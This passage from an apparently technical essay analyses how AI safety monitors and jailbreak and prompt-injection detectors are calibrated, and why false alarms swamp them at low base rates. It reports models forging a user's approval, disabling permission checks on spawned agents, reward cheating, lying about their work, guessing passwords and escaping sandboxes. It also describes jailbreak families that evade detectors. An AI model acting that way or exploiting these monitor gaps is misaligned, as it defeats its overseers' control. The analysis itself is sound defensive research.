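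$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than $\alpha$:

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

The last row gives the false-alarm rate at which two-thirds of the alarms at Axelsson's imaginary site would be correct. To promise that rate, a developer needs about 300,000 independent examples that someone has confirmed are harmless.

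Independence is hard to achieve. Fifty messages from one conversation provide much less evidence than fifty from different users, as do ten attempts at the same task compared with ten different tasks. One of Gao's tests used a monitor to predict when a web-browsing agent would fail at a task. The calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless task templates, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor raised no alarms, but Gao did not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

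A calibration set that barely meets the minimum forces the developer to use a very strict threshold. In another test, Gao's monitors had to recognise high-stakes requests, and the calibration set contained 69 ordinary ones. For a 5% limit, the only threshold that met the bound was the highest of the 69 scores. The monitors' false-alarm rates on new requests were 1% or less, and the best monitor caught 64% of the high-stakes requests. With more ordinary requests to calibrate on, Gao could have justified a lower threshold, which would probably have caught more.

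Without such a bound, a small calibration set tends to cause the opposite problem. Many of the log-based intrusion detectors use a version of Kitsune's simplest rule, with the highest score from an attack-free validation period as the threshold. If harmless traffic stays the same and no scores are tied, a new harmless node exceeds the highest of $N$ validation scores with probability

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

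The operator never chooses a false-alarm rate under this rule. The size of the validation set determines it.

Moon and colleagues demonstrated this with one trained model, using test data of about 281,600 nodes. When they set the threshold from a full validation day of 111,331 nodes, it gave 2 false alarms. They then set it from only 500 of those validation nodes, drawn at random, and repeated this 100 times. The median rose to 464 false alarms, and the middle half of the draws gave between 203 and 869. The formula fits these results well, predicting an average of about 2.5 false alarms with the full day and 562 with 500 nodes.

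The model and the test scores stayed the same throughout this experiment. A longer record of harmless activity would have removed nearly all of the false alarms, but a developer who saw hundreds of them might have started redesigning the network instead.

### One alarm per step or one per task

Even an accurate false-alarm rate can mislead an operator if it is given for the wrong unit, such as per model call rather than per task. An agent may call its model dozens of times during a task. If a monitor checks every call and any alarm stops the task, the chance that a false alarm stops the task grows with the number of calls.

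If each of $n$ harmless steps has a false-alarm rate of $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Gao calculates this for a rate of 5% per step:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

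Steps in the same task are rarely independent, since an unusual task may trigger several alarms while an ordinary one triggers none. If each task has $n$ steps and the alarm rate per step is $p$, the share of tasks with at least one alarm can be anywhere from $p$, when every step in an affected task raises an alarm, to $np$, when no task has more than one. For ten steps at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. Data about single steps cannot narrow this range unless the developer also knows which steps belong to the same task.

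Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the effect in an experiment with two agents. One agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and has instructions never to share it. The other asks for it repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds, and in some runs the first agent eventually reveals it. Before each model call, a linear probe on the first agent's activations estimates whether the call will leak the secret.

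Raghav set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asks for the secret. In new episodes with the Qwen3-32B model, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. It flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent never leaked the secret, close to the intended rate. But these harmless episodes had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of them contained at least one alarm and would have been stopped. The figure would have been about 69% if alarms were independent, but they tended to cluster in the same episodes.

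Raghav then looked for a stricter threshold, one that would raise an alarm in about one in 20 of the episodes without a leak:

| Threshold | Leaking episodes caught by the first leak | Other episodes with an alarm | Calls flagged in those other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set per call | 33 of 38 | 30 of 51 | 77 of 1,407 |
| Set per episode | 10 of 38 | 2 of 51 | 2 of 1,407 |

The detection rate dropped from 87% to 26% because a leaking call now has to score higher than almost every call in a long harmless episode. The 26% is slightly optimistic, since Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to show the tradeoff. A per-episode threshold set on the probe's training episodes raised an alarm in 29% of the new harmless episodes instead of 5%. A probe usually separates its own training examples better than new ones, so a developer needs separate harmless episodes to calibrate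 the threshold.

The better threshold depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the reviewer's workload, but if it stops the agent, the rate per episode matters more.

The same issue arises in log-based intrusion detection, where a node's score is often its highest across all time windows. The longer a harmless program is monitored, the more likely it is to get a high score in at least one window. Moon and colleagues point out that a threshold chosen over a short validation period may therefore fail over a longer one, even if the program's behaviour doesn't change.

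Gao's solution is to calibrate on the unit that triggers the response, in this case the task. Each harmless task gets the score of its highest-scoring step, and the developer sets the threshold from these scores. The threshold then accounts for any clustering, but a thousand steps from 50 tasks give only 50 calibration examples.

### A high AUROC with no detections

Even with enough harmless examples and a high AUROC, a developer may find that no threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate catches many harmful examples.

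Suppose 8 of 100 harmless tasks score higher than every harmful task, and the other 92 score lower than every harmful task. The AUROC is then 0.92. A threshold that allows five false alarms catches no harmful tasks, while one that allows eight catches all of them.

Gao found something similar in AgentDojo, a test environment in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The monitor used the agent's activations just after the agent received such an instruction to predict whether the agent would follow it. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely.

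The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold meant to give at most 5% false alarms, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once, and at the 10% threshold it flagged four. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, so both were stricter than necessary for the test cases.

Part of the gap arises because the AUROC of 0.922 was calculated on single attempts, while the threshold applies to the highest score among several attempts. Gao also calculated the AUROC on whole cases for a second monitor, which used only the last token of the request, and got 0.80. The test was also small, with 38 unsafe cases rather than the planned minimum of 40.

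The other monitors failed differently, by raising too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases, but the rate was 18.7% for the last-token monitor and 20% for both the monitor that read only the visible text and the one that combined text and activations. The thresholds came from 100 harmless calibration cases, which is enough for a 10% limit. Gao calculated that a rate as high as 18.7% would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases had come from the same source. The two sets used different user tasks, which evidently shifted the scores.

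Gao's combined monitors did better on two other tasks, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether a model would refuse a request. They stayed within their false-alarm limits on both, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At the 5% setting they caught 64% and 72% of the relevant cases, which is useful but well below what one might expect from the AUROCs.

The monitor with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at the false-alarm rate a developer chooses. When Gao trained the refusal monitor to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered detection.

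### Is the threshold or the detector at fault?

When a detector performs badly on new data, a developer can find out why by resetting the threshold using harmless examples from the new source. If detection recovers, the old threshold was the problem. If it doesn't, the scores fail to separate harmful from harmless inputs.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares thresholds from different data for detectors of prompt injection, attacks that use text to override a model's instructions. With a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on the jailbreak dataset's own harmless examples, the detector ProtectAI-v2 missed 14.1% of the jailbreaks. With a threshold from another set of harmless text, it missed 94.7%, because that threshold was far too high for the jailbreak dataset.

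The same detector was also tested on instructions hidden inside documents. The harmless documents scored so high that a 1% false-alarm rate required the highest possible threshold, and the detector missed 98.3% of the attacks in one dataset and 99.3% in another. These thresholds were already set using the same kind of documents, so further calibration would not have helped.

*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off in a model. It uses a common technique for generating text faster, in which a small model proposes words and a large model accepts or rejects them. The score is the share of words accepted. Clean inputs averaged about 0.68 for summaries and 0.83 for maths problems, while inputs with a trigger averaged far lower than clean inputs of any kind. The signal therefore persists when the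 workload changes, but a cutoff chosen on maths problems could flag many ordinary summaries. *SpecGuard* recommends calibrating on traffic representative of actual use, rather than training a new detector for each dataset.

### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether thresholds for detecting jailbreaks hold on new data. It tests five detectors on four language models with twelve families of jailbreak. The paper sets each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applies it to ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real users.

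They paid most attention to Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. MTK uses a reference bank of harmless and malicious prompts. At every layer of the model, it finds the harmless prompts whose activations are closest to the new prompt's and counts how many malicious prompts are closer still. An isolation forest then scores the sequence of counts. This algorithm splits data at random and treats points that are quickly separated from the rest as unusual. Zhang and colleagues fit the forest only to sequences from harmless prompts, and they used 200 curated harmless prompts to set 5% thresholds for the rival detectors they attacked.

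On curated prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues roughly reproduced MTK's published performance. On ToxicChat, the same thresholds flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts (2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate), depending on the language model.

With only 200 calibration prompts, some deviation is expected, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance would rarely raise the false-alarm rate above about 9%. They also recalibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, and the rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number. One reason is that MTK's reference bank contains other Dolly prompts, so new Dolly prompts score as especially normal, which lowers the threshold.

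The other detectors had similar trouble. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the 5% target. The results for Llama-2 show what happened when Tehabsim and colleagues replaced the curated threshold with one from about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts:

| Detector | False alarms on real prompts, curated threshold | Attacks detected, curated threshold | False alarms on real prompts, real-user threshold | Attacks detected, real-user threshold |
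|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

Recalibrating the threshold brought false alarms back to roughly 5%, but it also removed much of the apparent detection. MTK's 96.5% detection rate had depended on a threshold that would flag almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

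None of these five detectors uses reconstruction error. The linear probe learns from labelled safe and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which show how the model's weights would change in response to it, with those of safe and unsafe examples. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations resemble those of a refusal. Windowed perplexity is the closest to reconstruction error, and MTK, like a reconstruction-error detector, learns what is normal from harmless sequences. The monitors that Gao and Raghav tested are supervised classifiers. The bound on calibration size and the arithmetic for several steps apply to any score, but the measured false-alarm rates apply only to the detectors tested.

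When Chen and colleagues tested their reconstruction version with unfamiliar harmless text, its AUROC fell below 0.5 on all six models. This is the closest evidence on reconstruction error itself, and it suggests that reconstruction error is at least as sensitive to a change in harmless traffic as the scores in the table.

Real traffic also varies between sources. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but not exactly, so a developer who calibrates on public chat logs should expect some error when the product has different users. Repeating the calibration on a second source is one way to check. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, calibrated a set of safety monitors first on 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts and then on prompts from another chat collection, and the findings held.

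Moon and colleagues found a comparable mismatch in system logs. On one computer, the validation data contained only 70 network connections, 61 of which had not appeared in training. During the test, the detector raised 10,340 false alarms, 8,496 of them for connections that had not appeared in training. The study's two main detectors, Velox and Orthrus, score how badly a model predicts the type of each interaction between nodes, which isn't strictly reconstruction error. But the cause is familiar, since the validation data contained too few examples of harmless new connections, which were common in the test.

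### Attacks that recalibration still misses

Tehabsim and colleagues' averages hide large differences between types of attack. With MTK and thresholds from real users' prompts, at the 5% setting, they found several families that had a high AUROC but a very low detection rate:

| Attack | Language model | AUROC | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a template and a suffix to the request) | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
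| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Vicuna | 0.850 | 2.6% |
| Zulu (translates the request into Zulu) | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates) | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |

On Llama-2, the scores of the SAA prompts were bunched just below the threshold. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have increased detection from 11.4% to 100%. An operator might accept the extra false alarms, but could not know what they would gain without examples of the attack. A small error in the threshold can also determine whether the detector catches nearly all of these attacks or few of them.

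The original SAA prompts all contained the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a new set with 850 different ones. The detection rate on Llama-2 was still only 11.2%, but it rose to 93.5% when the suffix was removed. The suffix made harmful requests look more normal to the detector, even though the attackers in this test had not designed it to evade MTK.

A stricter limit on false alarms lowered detection rates. At the 1% setting, no detector using the model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average for any language model, although average AUROCs reached 0.962. On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate fell from 57.0% at the 5% setting to 12.5% at the 1% setting.

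Windowed perplexity did poorly on average but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, because its suffixes are such unlikely text. One detector can therefore catch attacks that another misses. All of these rates count attack prompts, whether or not they would have produced harmful answers.

A developer who discovers a gap can try to close it by changing the detector's reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA attacks, then recalibrated. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. The developer would have needed labelled examples of all twelve families to notice these changes.

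## How rare are unsafe outputs, and what would an alarm be worth?

A monitor's precision depends on how often the harm it looks for occurs, and for AI models that rate depends on what counts as harm. Someone may ask a model for something dangerous, or may be vulnerable enough that a bad answer could hurt them. The model may then give a harmful answer. It may also misbehave without being asked, for example by getting around a restriction to finish a task. Each of these has its own base rate, and developers count them in different units.

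### Risky messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot:

| Possible sign of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

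The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that 0.15% of roughly 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people a week. Most of them are presumably not trying to misuse the model, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often users ask for help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

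OpenAI calls the figures its current best estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. This is because anyone who measures a rare event with a classifier has to subtract the classifier's own false alarms. If the base rate is $b$, the detection rate $D$ and the false-alarm rate $F$, the classifier flags a share

$$q=bD+(1-b)F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{q-F}{D-F}.$$

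Suppose 0.01% of messages are worrying, and a classifier catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags about 0.108% of all messages, and about 93% of those flags are false. A developer who estimates the base rate from the share of messages flagged, and believes the false-alarm rate is 0.09%, will get 0.0225%, more than twice the true value. One who believes it is 0.11% will get a negative number. A developer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate very precisely for this estimate to be useful.

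### Harmful answers

Harmful answers should be rarer than risky messages, because the model handles many risky messages well. OpenAI reports that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced the rate of unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65% to 80%, but gives no absolute rate. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%.

OpenAI's automated graders judged 91% of the updated model's answers satisfactory on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the other 9% were also the failure rate in ordinary use, 45 in a million messages (0.05% × 9%) would get an unsatisfactory answer. The same calculation gives 8 in a million for psychosis and mania and 9 in a million for emotional reliance. These rough estimates are probably too high, since OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says the error rates do not represent average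 traffic. An answer can also fall short of OpenAI's standard without doing harm.

People also disagree about which answers are bad. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Similarly, when Tehabsim and colleagues hand-checked the labels from two standard tests of harmful answers to jailbreaks, they found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm.

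### Misbehaviour that the model starts itself

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports how often the model misbehaved without being asked to. Anthropic ran an automated monitor over the model's internal traffic, which included ordinary work and test transcripts. In less than 0.01% of completions (single responses), the monitor found the model working around a restriction to achieve what the user wanted. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In less than 0.001% of completions, the model planned to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off.

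Anthropic also reports a rate below 0.01% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and describes it as comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5.

These limits cover only what the monitor caught, so the true rates could be higher. They are rates per completion, and an agent may produce dozens of completions per task. If one completion in 10,000 involved misbehaviour and each task took 50 completions, as many as one task in 200 could involve misbehaviour. The base rate would then be much higher for a monitor that evaluates whole tasks than for one that evaluates single completions.

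### Why test rates are so much higher

For the same model, Anthropic also reports how often misbehaviour occurred during training and in tests:

| Behaviour | Where Anthropic measured it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launching agents without permission checks | Internal use | Under 0.001% of completions |
| Working around restrictions | Internal use | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Cheating that earned a reward | Training on coding tasks | About 0.06% of episodes |
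| Lying about its own work | Training | 0.18% of episodes |
| Exploiting flaws in a task to score well | New computer-use tests | About 15% |
| Looking for answers outside the task's materials | Training | About 20% of episodes |
| Trying to get past a login screen without credentials | Computer-use test built for this purpose | 100% of runs |

The rows describe different behaviours, so the differences between them don't all come from the setting. But the last row shows why a test can't supply a base rate. Anthropic had noticed during training that the model guessed passwords when it had none, so it built a test in which every run began with that problem. The test measured how often the model misbehaves in a situation, not how often the situation arises. Write $S$ for the situation and $M$ for the misbehaviour. The rate in use is

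$$P(M)=P(S)\,P(M\mid S)+P(\neg S)\,P(M\mid \neg S).$$

If one task in 10,000 led to such a login screen and the model guessed passwords nowhere else, it would guess them in one task in 10,000, even though the test result was 100%.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems), compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also says the improvement was measured in controlled tests. Nobody has published how often real tasks offer such openings, but if one in 1,000 did, a model with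 a 3.1% rate would use outside credentials or files in 31 of every million tasks.

Results of attack tests vary even more, because they depend on the attacker. Attempts to plant hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.07% of the time when it was operating a computer through its screen. In coding tasks, the rate was 9.26% with one attacker and 56.87% with a stronger one. Both coding attackers had trained on the 40 scenarios Anthropic used for the test, and they had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know their target in advance, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

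A test can also understate misbehaviour if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, where a judge model concluded that in 43% of transcripts the model's awareness of being tested had influenced one of its choices. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. So the 3.1% could be too low for the situations it covers, even though it is almost certainly far too high as a rate for all tasks.

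### Precision at different base rates

The reconstruction-error detector that Chen and colleagues built caught 64.2% of unsafe responses from one model at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With these two rates, Bayes' theorem gives the following results:

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm | False-alarm rate needed for half the alarms to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11.5% | 8 | 1 in 154 |
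| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 78 | 1 in 1,560 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.13% | 779 | 1 in 15,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.013% | 7,790 | 1 in 156,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0013% | 77,900 | 1 in 1,560,000 |

Half the alarms are correct when harmful and harmless events raise equally many, which means that $bD=(1-b)F$. Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

$$F=\frac{bD}{1-b}.$$

The last column holds only if the detector still catches 64.2% of harmful events at the stricter threshold, which is unlikely. If detection fell to 10%, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 15,600.

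Checking that a threshold achieves such low rates would also be hard. A developer would need about 47,000 independent harmless examples for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 15,600, and 4.7 million for 1 in 1,560,000, by the bound Gao uses for calibration sets. If the 4.7 million examples came from traffic in which one event in a million is harmful, about five would be harmful. Unless someone found and removed them, one could easily have the highest score and set the threshold.

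Using a test rate as the base rate makes a monitor look far better than it is. In this example, precision would be 29% at a base rate of 3.1%, but 0.04% at a base rate of 31 in a million.

Counting users instead of messages raises the base rate, but it can raise the false-alarm rate much more. In OpenAI's data, possible signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among weekly users as among messages. But false alarms accumulate over a user's messages, as they do over an agent's steps. If each harmless message had an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, 92% of harmless users who send 50 messages a week would trigger at least one. A monitor that scores whole users might still detect risks that a message monitor would miss, since OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages.

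### When to act on an alarm

Whether a precision of 1% is too low depends on what the operator does about an alarm. Let $p$ be the probability that the event is harmful, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of acting on a harmless event and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. If acting prevents the harm, its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, while the expected cost of doing nothing is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is cheaper when

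$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Suppose a missed harm costs $10,000. The costs of a false alarm in this table are also invented, and the last column applies to the same monitor as before:

| Response to an alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Lowest probability of harm that justifies it | Lowest base rate that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation and have someone review it | $2 | 0.02% | 1 in 64,000 |
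| Stop the agent's task | $20 | 0.2% | 1 in 6,400 |
| Block the user | $200 | 2% | 1 in 640 |

If 1 in 10,000 outputs is unsafe, 0.13% of the monitor's alarms are correct. An alarm is therefore enough to justify a review, but not to stop the agent or block the user.

The three responses also prevent different amounts of harm. Blocking a user can stop repeated abuse, but a false alarm takes the service away from someone who did nothing wrong. Stopping an agent can prevent an irreversible action if the alarm comes in time, but it may leave a job half finished. A reviewer who reads the log the next day is too late to prevent immediate harm. If a review prevents only a tenth of the harm on average, $C_{\text{miss}}$ falls to $1,000 and the required probability rises to 0.2%, the same as for stopping the agent.

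In practice, developers combine these responses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes both asynchronous monitoring, which does not delay the model's work, and separate measures that block an action. In several of the cases Anthropic's monitor found in Fable 5.1's traffic, an automatic permission check had already blocked the command.

Developers also adjust thresholds to the expected harm from a miss. Because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than earlier models, Anthropic chose what it calls a wider safety margin and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests. This fits the formula, since a higher $C_{\text{miss}}$ lowers the probability needed to justify a block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false alarms.

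Responding to an alarm can expose the user to a different harm from the one the alarm is meant to prevent, and this may not be obvious in advance. When certain safety classifiers raise an alarm about a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers it instead. This seems to inconvenience the user less than a refusal would. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, however, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack.

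Precision is an average over all alarms, and an alarm just above the threshold is usually less likely to be correct than one far above it. An operator should therefore apply the cost rule to each score. If a score $s$ is $\Lambda(s)$ times as common among harmful events as among harmless ones, acting on it is worthwhile when

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\,\Lambda(s)>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

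Even with an anomaly detector, an operator needs examples of harm to estimate $\Lambda(s)$.

### When a low-precision alarm is worth having

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. The monitor raises about 50,000 alarms and catches 64 of the harmful conversations. Reviewing the alarms at $2 each costs $100,000. If reviewers recognise every harmful conversation in time, they prevent $640,000 of harm, or $10,000 per conversation, so the monitor saves more than the reviews cost even though 99.87% of its alarms are false. The reviews would cost more than they save if they prevented less than about 16% of the harm in the conversations the monitor catches.

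Even if each alarm is worth reviewing, there may be more alarms than a team can handle. At five minutes each, 50,000 reviews would take more than 500 eight-hour working days. Analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues sometimes dismissed true alarms even when two of their six cases were real, so reviewers who see one real case in 780 could well miss a larger share.

The team can still benefit from reviewing only some of the alarms. It would expect to find 1.3 harmful conversations among 1,000 randomly chosen alarms, compared with 0.1 among 1,000 conversations chosen at random from all traffic. Reviewing alarms finds about 13 times as many because the monitor's detection rate (64.2%) is about 13 times its false-alarm rate (5%). This advantage is almost the same at any low base rate. Reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first would increase it further if those alarms are more likely to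 be correct.

Very costly harms can justify reviewing even rarer events. At a base rate of one in a million, a $2 review is worthwhile if a missed harm costs more than about $156,000. But a large enough $C_{\text{miss}}$ would justify reviewing even a conversation picked at random. High stakes are therefore a reason to look for harm, but a particular monitor helps to find it only if its detection rate for that harm is well above its false-alarm rate.

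The least disruptive responses to an alarm may not need a reviewer. OpenAI has expanded access to crisis hotlines and directs some sensitive conversations to safer models. If a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates looked for suicidal messages at OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.05%, its precision would be 0.64%. That would be far too low to justify calling an ambulance, but it might be enough for showing a hotline number. However, 5% of non-suicidal messages would also bring up the number, which could annoy users or teach them to ignore it.

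### Comparison with network attacks

Some risky messages are more common than the intrusions in Axelsson's hypothetical, which affected 2 in 100,000 audit records. OpenAI estimates that 50 in 100,000 messages are suicidal and 10 in 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. A higher base rate means fewer false alarms for each correct one, but at 50 in 100,000 the example monitor would still raise about 156.

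Harmful answers are rarer than the messages that prompt them, much as successful attacks on the supercomputing centre were rarer than failed attempts. If the rough estimates from OpenAI's difficult tests are too high, the base rates for bad answers about psychosis and emotional reliance are below Axelsson's. For misbehaviour the model starts on its own, Anthropic's limit of 0.01% is five times Axelsson's base rate, and its limit of 0.001% is half of it. These are only upper limits on what the monitor found, so the true rates could be above or below Axelsson's.

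For the most serious misbehaviour, the base rate is unknown. Anthropic's monitor found no case in which Fable 5.1 deliberately underperformed on a test, acted with overt malice or carried out a long-term plan to deceive. If a monitor would catch a share $D$ of such cases and finds none in $N$ independent completions, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{ND}.$$

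With a million completions and a detection rate of 64.2%, the limit is about 5 in a million. If the monitor catches only 1% of such cases, the limit is 300 in a million. Developers can't measure the detection rate directly without real examples to test the monitor on, and Anthropic has found no examples of these kinds of misbehaviour in its monitored traffic.

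## How can weak alarms be made useful?

Developers can make weak alarms useful by checking them before anyone acts on them. A more accurate monitor can check them, as can a person or an AI system with the right information. Developers can also wait for more evidence about the same user. Alarms too weak for these uses can still help developers choose which conversations to label.

### Two monitors in a row

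A cascade is a chain of monitors in which a cheap one scores everything and a more expensive one scores only what the cheap one flags. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. The first stage catches 64.2% of harmful conversations at a false-alarm rate of 5%, like the reconstruction-error detector in the earlier examples. The second stage catches 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, these conversations remain after each stage:

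| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first stage | 64 | 49,995 | 0.13% |
| After the second stage | 58 | 500 | 10.4% |

Precision rises from 0.13% to about 10%. At five minutes each, the remaining alarms take about six working days to review instead of more than 500. But detection falls from 64.2% to 58%, because the second stage misses some harmful conversations and can't recover any that the first stage failed to flag.

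In terms of odds, each stage multiplies what came before:

$$\text{odds of harm after both alarms}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{D_1}{F_1}\times\frac{D_2}{F_2}.$$

Here $b$ is the base rate, and $D$ and $F$ are each stage's detection and false-alarm rates. The second stage's rates have to come from conversations that the first stage flagged. These are stranger than average, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% on all harmless traffic may do much worse on them:

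| Share of first-stage false alarms that the second stage repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 500 | 10.4% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.1% |
| 20% (complete overlap) | 10,000 | 0.6% |

In the last row, every harmless conversation that sets off a false alarm in the second stage also sets one off in the first. Shared misses do less damage, because detection stays at 64.2% if the second stage misses only conversations that the first stage had already missed, but falls to 54.2% if all its misses are conversations that the first stage caught.

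A cascade's running cost depends mostly on harmless traffic, because nearly everything the first stage flags is harmless. *StepShield* (2026) tested a cascade that checks an agent's steps against fixed text patterns and sends unclear steps to a language model. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. The cascade cost about 74% less than using the language model on every step.

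*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that users never notice a false alarm in the first stage, so it wastes only some computation. Developers can therefore set a low threshold for the first stage, which sends more of the harmful cases to the second.

### Cascades in production

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe to monitor every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. In a month on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, which is fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe sent on. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals,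 so the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that.

The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier would need to check every exchange. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, while the new system adds about 1%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

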